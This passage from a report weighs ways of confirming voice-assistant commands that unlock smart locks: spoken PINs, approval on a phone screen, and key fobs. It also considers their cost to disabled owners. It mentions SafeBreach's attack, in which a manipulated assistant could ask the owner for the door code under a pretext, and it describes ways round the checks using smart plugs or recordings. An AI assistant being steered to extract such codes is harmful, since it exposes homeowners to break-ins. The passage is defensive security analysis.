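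Alexa also uses a PIN. According to Amazon's developer documentation, updated in September 2026, an owner must first enable unlocking in the Alexa app. When somebody then says "Alexa, unlock the front door", Alexa asks for a four-digit PIN, and after three wrong attempts it switches the feature off until the owner turns it on again in the app, according to the lock manufacturer Schlage (2023). If the PIN was chosen at random, a guesser has a 3 in 10,000 chance of unlocking the door before the feature is switched off.

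Overhearing is a bigger danger than guessing, because the owner has to say the code aloud every time, as Consumer Reports noted when the feature came out. A guest within earshot can learn it, which is one reason Woszczyk and colleagues reject spoken PINs. A PIN also gives everyone who knows it the same authority, so a child who has overheard it can open the door at two in the morning.

A PIN stops dialogue on television from opening the door by accident. It would probably also have stopped SafeBreach's attack, since few people would recite a door code when asked whether they were still there. But an attacker who controls what the assistant says could ask for the code under another pretext.

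If a voice request needs approval on the owner's phone, a burglar can start the request with a recording but can't approve it. The Gemini mobile app goes further and does not unlock doors by voice. According to Google's help page, it opens the Google Home app or offers a link to it, and the owner operates the lock there. The owner can save the lock's passcode on one phone and then unlock the door from that phone with a tap. In November 2026, *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026) announced keyless entry. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the month's updates include home keys in Google Wallet, the company's app for payment cards and passes.

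A screen can also show the owner exactly what they are approving, whereas someone can say "yes" without knowing what they are agreeing to. This helps only if the owner looks at the screen. In SafeBreach's second version, for example, the phone displayed the decisive question the whole time.

#### Who bears the burden

Moving confirmation to a screen has taken a working feature away from some owners. Nuki, another lock manufacturer, tells customers that they currently cannot lock or unlock their doors by voice through Google Home, because of the switch to Gemini and the PIN requirement. Google's guide does not require a PIN for locking, which is the safer action. In the Google forum thread *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a motorcyclist asks Google to restore spoken codes. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, a thread on a device maker's forum, Joe describes how he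 used to unlock his door by voice and PIN as he pulled into the driveway. These individual complaints do not show how many people the change affects.

A reply to Joe suggests linking the lock to a spare smart plug as a workaround, so that switching on the plug also opens the door. The assistant treats a plug as harmless and asks for no code. Sesame would also miss the risk, because it checks the function a command names, not what happens afterwards. In this case, a strict rule could leave the door less secure than the PIN did, because anyone who knew the plug's name could open it.

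Drivers and motorcyclists mostly lose convenience, but people who cannot easily use a screen can lose much more. A blind owner may be able to approve a request with a screen reader but still has to find the phone and operate it. Someone with little use of their hands may have bought a voice-controlled lock because keys and phones are difficult, and blocking voice unlocking removes the reason for having it. A spoken PIN suits both owners better, but not someone who has trouble remembering numbers or whose speech the recogniser often gets wrong. Neither Woszczyk and colleagues nor SafeBreach tested confirmation with disabled users, so this report has no measure of how often each method would shut them out.

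Google's guide for device makers allows a manufacturer to have the assistant skip the PIN when an electronic key fob is close to the door and ask for it when the fob is absent. In Wang and colleagues' rule, the fob is part of the circumstances *c*. When the fob is nearby, the user needs neither a screen nor a memorised code. An owner could attach it to a wheelchair or a bag and then open the door with the spoken command alone. But having the fob near the door doesn't prove that its owner gave the command. If it hangs on a hook in the hall, a recording played through the letterbox will open the door without a PIN.
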